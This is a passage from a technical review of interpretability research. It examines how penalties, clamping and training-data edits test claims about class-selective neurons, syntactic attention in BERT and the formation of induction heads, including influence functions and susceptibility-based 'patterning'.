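$$u = 3a + 2b, \qquad v = 2a + 3b.$$

With only these two classes, $u$ and $v$ each have a selectivity of $(3-2)/(3+2) = 0.2$. A later layer can still recover the cat detector exactly, as $a = (3u - 2v)/5$, so the selectivity has moved from single units to a combination of them.

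Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. One was to compare networks using canonical correlation analysis, a similarity measure that ignores any reversible linear mixing of units. If the penalty had only mixed the units, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one as closely as it resembles another penalised network. Penalised networks resembled ordinary ones less than they resembled each other at every setting except the weakest one for ResNet18.

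This shows that the penalty did more than mix the units, but not that it reduced selectivity. In a second, more direct check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Near the output, the networks apparently kept class information in combinations of units even when individual units were less selective.

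### Selectivity in early training

It is unclear why networks learn so much selectivity if they do not need it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied this question in ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the full ImageNet dataset. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

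Ranadive and colleagues then applied a much stronger penalty, $\alpha = -20$, to the early and intermediate layers only. Networks with the penalty from the start did significantly worse than ordinary ones. Networks where it began at epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 did almost as well as ordinary ones, so the penalty seemed to matter only during the first epoch.

They conclude that selective neurons help the network to start learning and remain afterwards as a vestige. Ablation at different epochs partly supports this. Removing the most selective neurons did more damage early in training than later, while removing random neurons did about the same damage throughout. But removing random neurons was more harmful than removing selective ones at every epoch, and the trend was less clear in one of the three groups of layers.

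Another of their experiments suggests that selectivity's early role is less essential. A network penalized for only the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20, while one penalized for 60 epochs never did. Selectivity can apparently make whatever contribution it makes to learning later than usual.

The harm from the lasting penalty has two plausible explanations. Selectivity may help a network start learning, after which it can continue even under a strong penalty. Or a penalty this strong may disrupt training while the weights are still close to random, for reasons largely unrelated to selectivity. At $\alpha = -1$, penalising from the start made little difference. A matched control that applied an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property from the first epoch would help to decide between the two explanations.

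### Selective neurons and understandable neurons

Biderman and colleagues describe selective neurons as "monosemantic", meaning that each responds to a single concept, and cite this work as showing that monosemantic neurons damage performance. But class selectivity does not measure how understandable a neuron is. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a neuron that detects fur would be easy to understand, but it would score only about 0.33 if it responded equally to half of the classes and not at all to the rest. A neuron that responded equally to only two unrelated classes, such as a breed of cat and a type of car, would score 0.998. Penalising the index therefore does not test whether understandable neurons help or harm a network.

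In late 2026, several researchers defended single neurons without relying on class selectivity. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in image and language models are understandable. Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, an image classifier studied closely in early interpretability research. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn, so the result is some evidence that understandable neurons and good performance do not generally conflict.

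Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make a more technical case that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's calculation as well as by what activates it. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both in a prompt about the Gospel writer and in an unrelated prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

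Understandable neurons do not guarantee an understandable network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. These are mostly claims about content and use in finished networks, and Leavitt and Morcos's results neither support nor contradict them.

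### Syntactic attention in BERT

Suppression has also produced evidence for a learning claim. BERT is a language model that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another may link it to its verb, "builds". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this specialisation syntactic attention structure and ask whether BERT needs it to learn grammar.

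They measured the structure by testing how well attention picked out each word's grammatical parent (the word it modifies or depends on). For each type of grammatical relation, they chose the head whose strongest attention most often fell on the parent, then calculated the share of all parents that these heads identified correctly. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

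During ordinary training, the attention score rises abruptly at a point that Chen and colleagues call the structure onset. The BLiMP score starts to climb steeply soon afterwards, at the capabilities onset. Both onsets occur during a steep drop in loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps.

The sequence suggests that the structure makes the ability possible, but it could also be a coincidence of timing. A comparison of 25 finished BERT models that differed only in seed gave reason for doubt, because models with more of the structure were not significantly better at grammar or at predicting words. That is weak evidence against the learning claim, since a model might need only a certain amount of the structure and gain nothing from more. Chen and colleagues therefore manipulated the structure directly, with the loss

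$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \left( \max_{h,\ell} A^{(h,\ell)}_{ij} + \max_{h,\ell} A^{(h,\ell)}_{ji} \right).$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is BERT's usual loss, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $A^{(h,\ell)}_{ij}$ is the attention between words $i$ and $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical relations. The penalty applies to whichever head links a pair most strongly, so moving the link to a different head does not avoid it.

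The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. The researchers trained each model further on these tasks before testing it.

| Training | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
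| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Under full suppression, neither onset clearly appeared, and BLiMP accuracy was 7 points lower than the ordinary model's. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. That conclusion is too strong for the ability as a whole, because the suppressed model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it would have learned through the structure.

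When Chen and colleagues instead applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, models acquired the structure sooner and more strongly after the penalty ended, and at 100,000 steps they predicted hidden words slightly better than ordinary models. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy that relies more on distant context, and that a short delay lets the model learn some of both.

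The benefit was small, though, and faded with longer training. The 3,000-step duration was also chosen as the best of several by the same loss, which tends to exaggerate an advantage. The harm from bad timing was clearer. In the fully suppressed model, the other strategy began to develop at around 6,000 steps. Removing the penalty during that change produced the worst models, and removing it much later prevented the usual jump in syntactic attention. This resembles the sensitive periods that researchers find when they change the order of training data.

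### Side effects of a penalty

A head that links an adjective to its noun may serve other functions through the same attention, and the penalty suppresses those too. Grammatically related words also tend to be close together. In the fully suppressed BERT, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, and the model learned to use long stretches of context sooner than usual. The lower BLiMP score might therefore come from a general loss of attention to nearby words.

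Chen and colleagues accept that a related factor could be responsible, but they argue that the penalty targets grammatical links specifically and that the capabilities onset always followed the structure onset, even when they shifted the structure onset by changing how long they suppressed syntactic attention. The timing is good evidence that grammatical ability depends on something that develops together with syntactic attention. It is weaker evidence that this attention matters because it is grammatical, since attention to nearby words could have shifted in time along with it. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would be a useful control.

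The promotion experiment helps to rule out the explanation that suppressing the structure reduced grammatical ability only by making the model worse overall. Promoting the structure raised the loss and lowered the GLUE score more than suppressing it did, but accuracy on BLiMP, which tests grammatical ability, stayed at 0.74.

For the image classifiers, side effects of the penalty could explain the apparent harm from too much selectivity. A unit can achieve a high index by staying silent on nearly every image, and a network full of silent units would do badly even if selectivity itself were harmless. Leavitt and Morcos found that most units were still active on at least 80% of images at $\alpha = 0.7$, where accuracy had already fallen. They also ruled out permanently inactive units as the cause in ResNet20. Ranadive and colleagues found that both suppressing and promoting selectivity made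 networks predict a few classes too often during the first epochs. This could be how a change in selectivity impairs learning, or it could be a separate effect of the penalty.

### Clamping the parts of an induction head

Clamping is more targeted than a penalty because the researcher chooses exactly which activations to fix. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) uses clamping to study how induction heads form in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. The model sees two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, it should answer 0. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model has to find the answer in the context.

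At first, the model learns only to choose between the two labels it has seen, which gives 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss drops suddenly, accuracy approaches 100%, and induction heads appear.

Several heads in the second layer become induction heads. Ablating any one of them after training has almost no effect, except that ablating the strongest lowers accuracy by about 1 point. To test whether the model needs several heads to learn, Singh and colleagues switched off all but one second-layer head from the start of training. They did this for each of the eight heads in turn, and the model learned the task almost perfectly each time, though later than the full model did.

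They then asked why the change is so sudden. A simple model suggests an answer. Suppose a network has to learn three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product should equal $a^*b^*c^*$, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^*b^*c^* - abc\right)^2.$$

Training changes $a$ at a rate proportional to

$$bc\left(a^*b^*c^* - abc\right).$$

If $b$ and $c$ start near zero, $a$ hardly moves, and $b$ and $c$ are stuck for the same reason. The loss stays on a plateau until all three have grown enough to help each other, and then it falls quickly. If the researcher clamps $b$ and $c$ to their correct values, the rate becomes

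$$(b^*c^*)^2\,(a^* - a),$$

so $a$ approaches its target along a smooth exponential curve with no plateau. A sudden drop that survives clamping therefore suggests that at least two interacting parts remain to be learned.

Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to a model with a single induction head. They supplied correct activations for some steps of the mechanism and trained the rest.

| Steps clamped | Steps left to learn | Course of the loss |
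|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | All others | Similar plateau and drop |
| All first-layer steps | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop of about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer steps and matching | Small plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer steps and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
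| First-layer steps and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

They conclude that the sudden change comes mainly from three interacting parts: the first-layer steps, matching and copying. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

Looking at saved checkpoints would not have revealed this. When Singh and colleagues supplied perfect matching only while testing checkpoints from ordinary training, copying still seemed to emerge suddenly. In ordinary training, copying develops alongside the other parts, so its progress also reflects theirs.

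Clamping has side effects of its own. Fixing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference to learning, but fixing all eight slowed it severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of those heads normally help the model learn to copy. They also tried freezing weights, by giving a new model the trained first layer of another model. The new model learned much faster if both had started from the same seed, because models with different seeds store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer then has to learn which directions to read. They therefore clamped activations instead, although their first-layer clamp also made the task slightly easier by keeping apart information that the model normally mixes.

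Clamping also showed why changes to the training data delay induction heads. More character classes and more labels both postponed the sudden drop in loss, and the two effects looked much the same in the ordinary loss curves. With the other parts clamped, Singh and colleagues found that more classes slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching.

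## Editing training text to test a known circuit

To test a claim about which training text caused induction heads to form, a researcher has to identify that text and then retrain with less or more of it. Two studies from 2026 did both. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan selected text by its estimated effect on a single attention head. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet started from the internal change they wanted and calculated which data should produce it.

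### Influence functions

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to some property of a model. Retraining without each example in turn would measure this, but doing so for millions of examples would take too much compute. An influence function instead estimates each contribution from the slope and curvature of the loss.

Let $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over all examples. Now give one example a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new best weights $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$, and since the slope is zero at a minimum,

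$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

The slope of $R$ was zero at $\hat\theta$. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, gives the rate at which that slope grows as the weights move away. For small $\epsilon$ the condition therefore becomes

$$H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta).$$

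If $f(\theta)$ is the property of interest, the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on it:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,f) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta).$$

The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the weights. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks this push in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. The first factor converts the resulting movement into a change in $f$. Suppose a model has one weight, the loss on $z$ has slope −4, the curvature is 2 and $f$ has slope 0.5. The influence is $-0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-4) = 1$, so giving $z$ more weight should raise $f$.

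### The score for one attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan restrict this formula to the head they are studying. With $\theta_h$ for that head's own weights, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}_h(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f(\theta)^\top\, \hat H_{\theta_h}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h}\mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

Both gradients and the approximate Hessian $\hat H_{\theta_h}$ now cover only $\theta_h$, and $f$ measures how well the head does its supposed job. For an induction head, the researchers generate $M$ random sequences that contain repeats and compute

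$$f_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_t \left\langle r_t^{(m)},\; W_U[:,\,y_t^{(m)}]\right\rangle.$$

Here $r_t$ is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. $W_U[:,y]$ is the vector whose dot product with the residual stream gives the logit of token $y$, so each term is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct copy. For a previous-token head, $f$ is the average attention to the preceding token.

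Even one head's Hessian is too large to invert directly, so the researchers approximate it with EK-FAC, which builds a layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. They treat the query and key matrices as one block because together they determine where the head attends. The value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies, are each a separate block. The final score is the sum over the three blocks.

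The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but induction heads form early, while the loss is still falling. The induction head's score also leaves out indirect effects, such as when a training example strengthens a previous-token head that the induction head depends on. The scores can therefore only help choose which text to edit, and the evidence for a claim about a circuit's origin has to come from retraining.

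### Retraining Pythia on edited text

Pythia is a family of language models with public training data in a known order. Chen, Luo and Pan retrained the four smallest models with the official settings, seeds and data order. They scored every training sequence in a window around when the target induction head forms. In this window, the head's prefix-matching score rises from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

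| Model | Training steps in the window | Sequences scored | Top sequences edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 deleted or 100,000 duplicated |

The edits covered just under 10% of the scored sequences, except for duplication in the largest model, which covered about 12%. To delete a sequence, the researchers ignored its gradient when training reached it. To duplicate the top sequences, they inserted an extra copy of each at a fixed step, such as step 900 for the 14M model. In control runs, they deleted or inserted the same number of random sequences.

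Deleting the high-scoring sequences delayed or weakened the target head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Random edits had little effect. These results held for both induction heads and previous-token heads. In the 14M model, the researchers also ablated the induction head at successive checkpoints and measured how far the logit of the correct copy fell. The edited runs ranked in the same order on this measure, so the edits had changed what the head contributed to the output as well as where it attended.

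These results concern one target head per model. In the 14M model, no head's induction score changed by more than about 0.1, and most scores moved in the same direction. In the 160M model, some heads weakened while others strengthened, and one head's score fell by 0.26. Other heads in a larger model can apparently take over some of the copying. If so, the change in the target head's score overstates the effect on copying as a whole.

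### Which text builds induction heads

The highest-scoring sequences were extremely repetitive. They included program code, LaTeX, database records, XML files full of encoded colour settings, and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence. Sequences selected for one induction head also affected the other induction heads, but had much less effect on other kinds of heads.

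Chen, Luo and Pan tested whether the influence score is only a compute-intensive way to find repetition. They built a control set from text that matched the selected sequences in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, entropy and subject area. Inserting the selected sequences had a larger effect than inserting the control text. A simpler score that measured only the head's attention, and ignored whether it copied the right token, also picked less effective text. So the claim that repeated pairs of tokens produce induction heads seems incomplete, though the experiment does not identify what else the selected text supplies.

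The researchers then tried to make such text artificially. They gave the top 2,000 sequences from the 14M model to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote a program for each one to generate new text. The table shows the induction head's score at the end of the training window, with and without the synthetic text.

| Model trained | Source of the patterns | Sequences added | Score without | Score with | Relative gain |
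|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.521 | 2.6% |

Patterns from the smallest model worked in all four models, and worked better in the 160M model than that model's own patterns. This is evidence that the same features of text drive the heads at each of these sizes. But the absolute gains are only about 0.05, and the window ends soon after the head's rapid growth, so the synthetic text may have hastened an increase that would have happened anyway. Loss on Wikipedia text and recall of facts did not noticeably worsen.

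Chen, Luo and Pan also varied the amount and spacing of the added text in the 14M model. They inserted between 12,500 and 100,000 sequences, either all at step 900 or spread evenly over steps 900 to 1,400. With natural high-scoring text, larger amounts worked better, and spreading the text out always worked better than inserting it all at once. The researchers suggest that inserting it all at once disrupts training because the text differs so much from the usual mixture. Synthetic text did better than natural text at up to 50,000 sequences but worse at 100,000, perhaps because that many sequences made from a fixed set of patterns become redundant. Spreading out the synthetic text helped with small amounts but hurt with large ones, and the researchers don't explain why.

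### The parallel change in in-context learning

In the same retrained models, Chen, Luo and Pan tracked a close variant of Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which changed along with the induction heads. Deleting the selected text made models worse at using a long context, and duplicating it made them better.

The researchers call this direct causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning. It is stronger than a correlation across ordinary checkpoints because the researchers caused the change. But they changed the training text, which affected both the heads and the in-context learning score. Repetitive text might improve in-context learning without acting through the heads, and the researchers accept that there may be hidden confounders. The score also mostly reflects copying, as Şahin and colleagues argued, so the result does not extend to few-shot learning.

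### Faster or slower formation

Models trained with the deletions and models trained with the duplicates eventually reached similar induction scores, so the edits mainly changed how quickly the heads formed. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the high-scoring sequences as necessary for the heads to develop, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

This is unsurprising given how influence is distributed. If the top 10% of sequences supply at most half of the influence, deleting them leaves at least half, spread over hundreds of thousands of other sequences. The high-scoring sequences were also spread evenly over time, with no cluster just before the heads appeared. When the researchers replaced the high-scoring sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training, the substitutes also worked, and clearly better than random text.

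In another run, the researchers ignored the gradients of a random 95% of the sequences in the window, and the heads still developed noticeably. This shows that the heads can form with far less text of every kind, but not that they can form without repetitive text, because random masking keeps the mixture of text the same. The researchers conclude that evidence for the mechanism accumulates steadily until the head forms, and that repetitive text makes it form sooner.

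The evidence still supports one claim about the origin of induction heads, that repetitive text makes them form sooner. Testing whether a model would form them without any text in which copying helps prediction requires a more thorough edit of the training text, and one of Wang and Murfet's experiments comes close to making one.

### Susceptibilities

Wang and Murfet choose their edits using susceptibilities, a measure introduced in *Structural Inference* (2025). The measure is based on a large hypothetical collection of copies of a trained network, each with slightly different weights. Copies with weights $w$ appear in proportion to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$, so those with lower loss are more common. Here $L(w)$ is the average loss, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the collection is weighted towards low loss. In Bayesian terms, the collection is a local posterior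 distribution.

An observable $\phi(w)$ is any number computed from the weights, and $\langle\phi\rangle$ is its average over the collection. For an attention head, $\phi$ is the increase in loss when only that head's weights vary. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to an example $z$ is the rate at which this average changes as the training data shift slightly towards $z$. With $h$ for the size of the shift and $\ell_z$ for the loss on $z$,

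$$\chi_z = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle}{\partial h} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi,\; \ell_z - L\right].$$

The second expression lets researchers estimate a susceptibility without retraining. Giving $z$ more weight makes copies that do badly on $z$ rarer. If those copies tend to have a high $\phi$, the average of $\phi$ falls. Researchers can sample weights around the trained network by continuing to train it with added noise, then compute the covariance.

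*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) notes that this quantity is known as a local Bayesian influence function when the observable is the loss on a particular example. It shares the main limitation of influence functions, which is that it describes an infinitesimal change in the data. It also describes an average over imagined copies rather than what happens when training continues, a distinction that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) draws. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that ordinary training may not find the solutions that the posterior favours, and treat their retraining experiments as evidence on whether it does.

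### Working backwards from structure to data

Patterning uses susceptibilities in reverse. Take two observables, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, averaged over the collection, and two kinds of text. Ignoring constant factors, suppose the susceptibilities are

$$\begin{pmatrix} d\mu_1 \\ d\mu_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} dh_1 \\ dh_2 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $dh_1$ and $dh_2$ are the changes in the amounts of the two kinds of text. To raise $\mu_1$ by 1 and leave $\mu_2$ alone, invert the matrix:

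$$\begin{pmatrix} dh_1 \\ dh_2 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding 0.4 of the first kind of text would raise $\mu_1$ by 1.2 and $\mu_2$ by 0.4. Also removing 0.2 of the second kind would lower $\mu_1$ by 0.2 and $\mu_2$ by 0.4, for a net increase of 1.0 in $\mu_1$ and no change in $\mu_2$.

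A real dataset has far more examples than observables, so many different edits would achieve the same target. Wang and Murfet take the smallest one, which the pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ of the susceptibility matrix provides:

$$dh_{\text{opt}} = \chi^\dagger\, d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

### Changing the weight of repeated tokens

Wang and Murfet first applied the method to induction heads in a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no multi-layer perceptrons. They computed a susceptibility for every head and token, which gave each token a list of 16 numbers. The second principal component of these lists, the direction of second-greatest variation, mostly separated tokens that complete a repeated phrase from other tokens, especially word endings. It also separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads.

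They then multiplied the loss on tokens at the "repeated phrase" end of this direction by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens at the other end kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the average loss as making the model predict the token twice. At weight 0, the model still receives the repeated tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them.

For each weight, the researchers trained four models for about 20,000 steps, well past when induction heads normally form. At weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to develop. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier than usual and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models at weight 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models at weight 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern.

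This edit went much further than the deletions in Pythia. It removed the training signal for all strongly repetitive tokens throughout training, whereas Chen, Luo and Pan removed only the highest-scoring sequences in a limited window. Both results are consistent with the heads forming once a model has trained on enough copying. However, the comparison is loose because the models are very different, and the heads might still have formed with more than 20,000 steps of training.

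The edit had side effects. Setting the weight to 0 also changed the model's susceptibilities to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. In the runs that Wang and Murfet compared, every altered weighting gave a higher loss on the original data than weight 1, and weight 0 gave the highest. The experiment had no control runs that gave the same weights to random tokens, but a random reweighting would be unlikely to both eliminate induction heads at weight 0 and multiply them at weight 4. A more useful control would select repeated tokens by a simple rule. Şahin and colleagues did roughly that when they excluded predictable repeats from the loss, and they also found far fewer induction heads. The result therefore supports the origin claim well, but it is weaker evidence that susceptibilities were needed to find the right tokens. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much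 computation as training the model.

### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment in *Patterning* is a stricter test because it requires predicting which of two algorithms a network will learn. A small transformer reads up to 40 brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested, as in "(()())". The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but nests them wrongly, such as "())(". Two rules therefore fit the training data perfectly. One, Nested, checks the order of the brackets, and the other, Equal-Count, only compares the totals. Testing the network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, since Nested rejects them all and Equal-Count accepts them all.

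To predict the choice, Wang and Murfet use the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. It measures how quickly the volume of good weights around a solution shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If halving the permitted excess loss leaves half the volume, $\lambda = 1$, and if it leaves a quarter, $\lambda = 2$. A low coefficient means that many nearby weights work almost equally well. When two solutions have the same training loss, the theory says that the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient:

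$$\log\frac{p(\text{Nested})}{p(\text{Equal-Count})} \approx (\lambda_{EQ} - \lambda_N)\,\log n.$$

To promote Nested, the researchers want to lower $\lambda_N$ and raise $\lambda_{EQ}$. The susceptibility matrix has one row for each of the two solutions and one column for each training sequence. If the rows are uncorrelated and equally large, inverting the matrix gives each sequence a weight proportional to $\chi^{EQ} - \chi^{N}$, the difference between its effects on the two coefficients.

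The researchers measured this difference for 1,024 sequences, using three existing models close to each rule, and looked for features that the extreme cases shared. One group, which they called "almost nested", contained correctly nested sequences with two extra closing brackets at the end. They predicted that more of these would raise $\lambda_N$ and so favour Equal-Count. In the other group, "almost equal", the totals differed by two and closing brackets were ahead for much of the sequence. More of these should raise $\lambda_{EQ}$ and favour Nested.

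They generated new sequences of each type and substituted them for random incorrect sequences in the training set, which had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect sequences. The first edit removed 36,600 incorrect sequences and added two copies of 18,300 almost nested ones. The second removed 67,100 and added four copies of 19,000 almost equal ones. They then trained 100 models on each dataset, using ten seeds and ten orderings of the data.

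| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Extra almost nested sequences | Towards Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Extra almost equal sequences | Towards Nested | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction. After the first edit, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. Both rules classify every added sequence correctly, so the edits changed how models generalise without showing them any sequences on which the rules disagree.

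### A correct prediction with the wrong mechanism

Wang and Murfet also checked whether the coefficients had moved as intended. They measured the coefficients of 15 of the original models, ranging from Equal-Count to Nested, on all three datasets. As planned, the almost nested sequences raised the coefficient for Nested models and hardly changed it for Equal-Count models.

The almost equal sequences were supposed to raise the coefficient for Equal-Count models, but it fell instead. It fell much more for Nested models, so the difference between the two still moved in favour of Nested. An example with invented numbers shows why behaviour could not reveal the error.

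| | Change in $\lambda_N$ | Change in $\lambda_{EQ}$ | Change in $\lambda_{EQ} - \lambda_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Similar to what happened | −3 | −1 | +2 |

The theory predicts behaviour from the last column alone, and infinitely many internal changes give the same value in that column. The experiment supported one link in the argument, from the difference in coefficients to the choice of rule, but the prediction about how the data would affect Equal-Count had the wrong sign. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed this error and counted the second edit as a full success.

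The error would matter if someone used that prediction for something else. Suppose a third rule also fitted the data and its coefficient stayed the same. The intended change would make Equal-Count less likely than before relative to the third rule, but the actual change would make it more likely.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the edit was too large for a theory of infinitesimal changes. This is plausible, since the edit replaced two-thirds of the incorrect sequences. The choice of sequences may also have contributed. Those with the most extreme susceptibilities in this direction were correctly nested and had no obvious pattern, so the researchers chose incorrect sequences that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe.

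A simpler explanation of the behaviour doesn't involve the coefficients. In an almost equal sequence, the totals of opening and closing brackets differ only slightly, but closing brackets often outnumber opening ones partway through, which is never allowed in a nested sequence. Training on thousands of such examples rewards a network for using the order of the brackets, as Nested requires. Both explanations predict the same shift in accuracy, so observing it doesn't distinguish between them. Measuring the coefficients in the 100 retrained models, as well as the original ones, would better test whether the coefficients explain which rule each network learned.

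### Large edits and larger models

Influence functions also have a mismatch between infinitesimal theory and finite edits. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested them on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on example questions and answers. They ranked the examples by their estimated effect on whether four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer unanswerable questions. They deleted the top-ranked 2.5% or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were inconsistent and sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other weights did no better.

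Rewriting the answers in the same examples to decline the question worked much more reliably and had more effect than rewriting random examples. In a similar test on refusing harmful requests, one benchmark score was 0.792 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.779 and 0.784 after deleting or doubling examples. It rose to 0.880 when the researchers rewrote the examples ranked as most helpful to refusal, compared with 0.795 when they rewrote random ones. Rewriting answers to comply with requests lowered the score to about 0.34, whether the examples were selected or random. Influence scores can therefore help researchers choose which examples to rewrite, even when the scores fail to predict the effect of deletion. That deletion worked for induction heads is not a reason to expect it to work for whole behaviours.

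Patterning has had more success at this scale. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied it to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. The model preferred long, heavily formatted answers. Reweighting its training pairs raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points over five seeds on test cases where the plainer answer was correct, and lowered it by 14.0 points where the fancier answer was correct. The observables were losses on a benchmark, so the experiment tested how data affect behaviour and did not test any circuit. The edit was again far outside the range where the theory strictly applies, and Wang and colleagues claim only that the theory supplied a useful direction.

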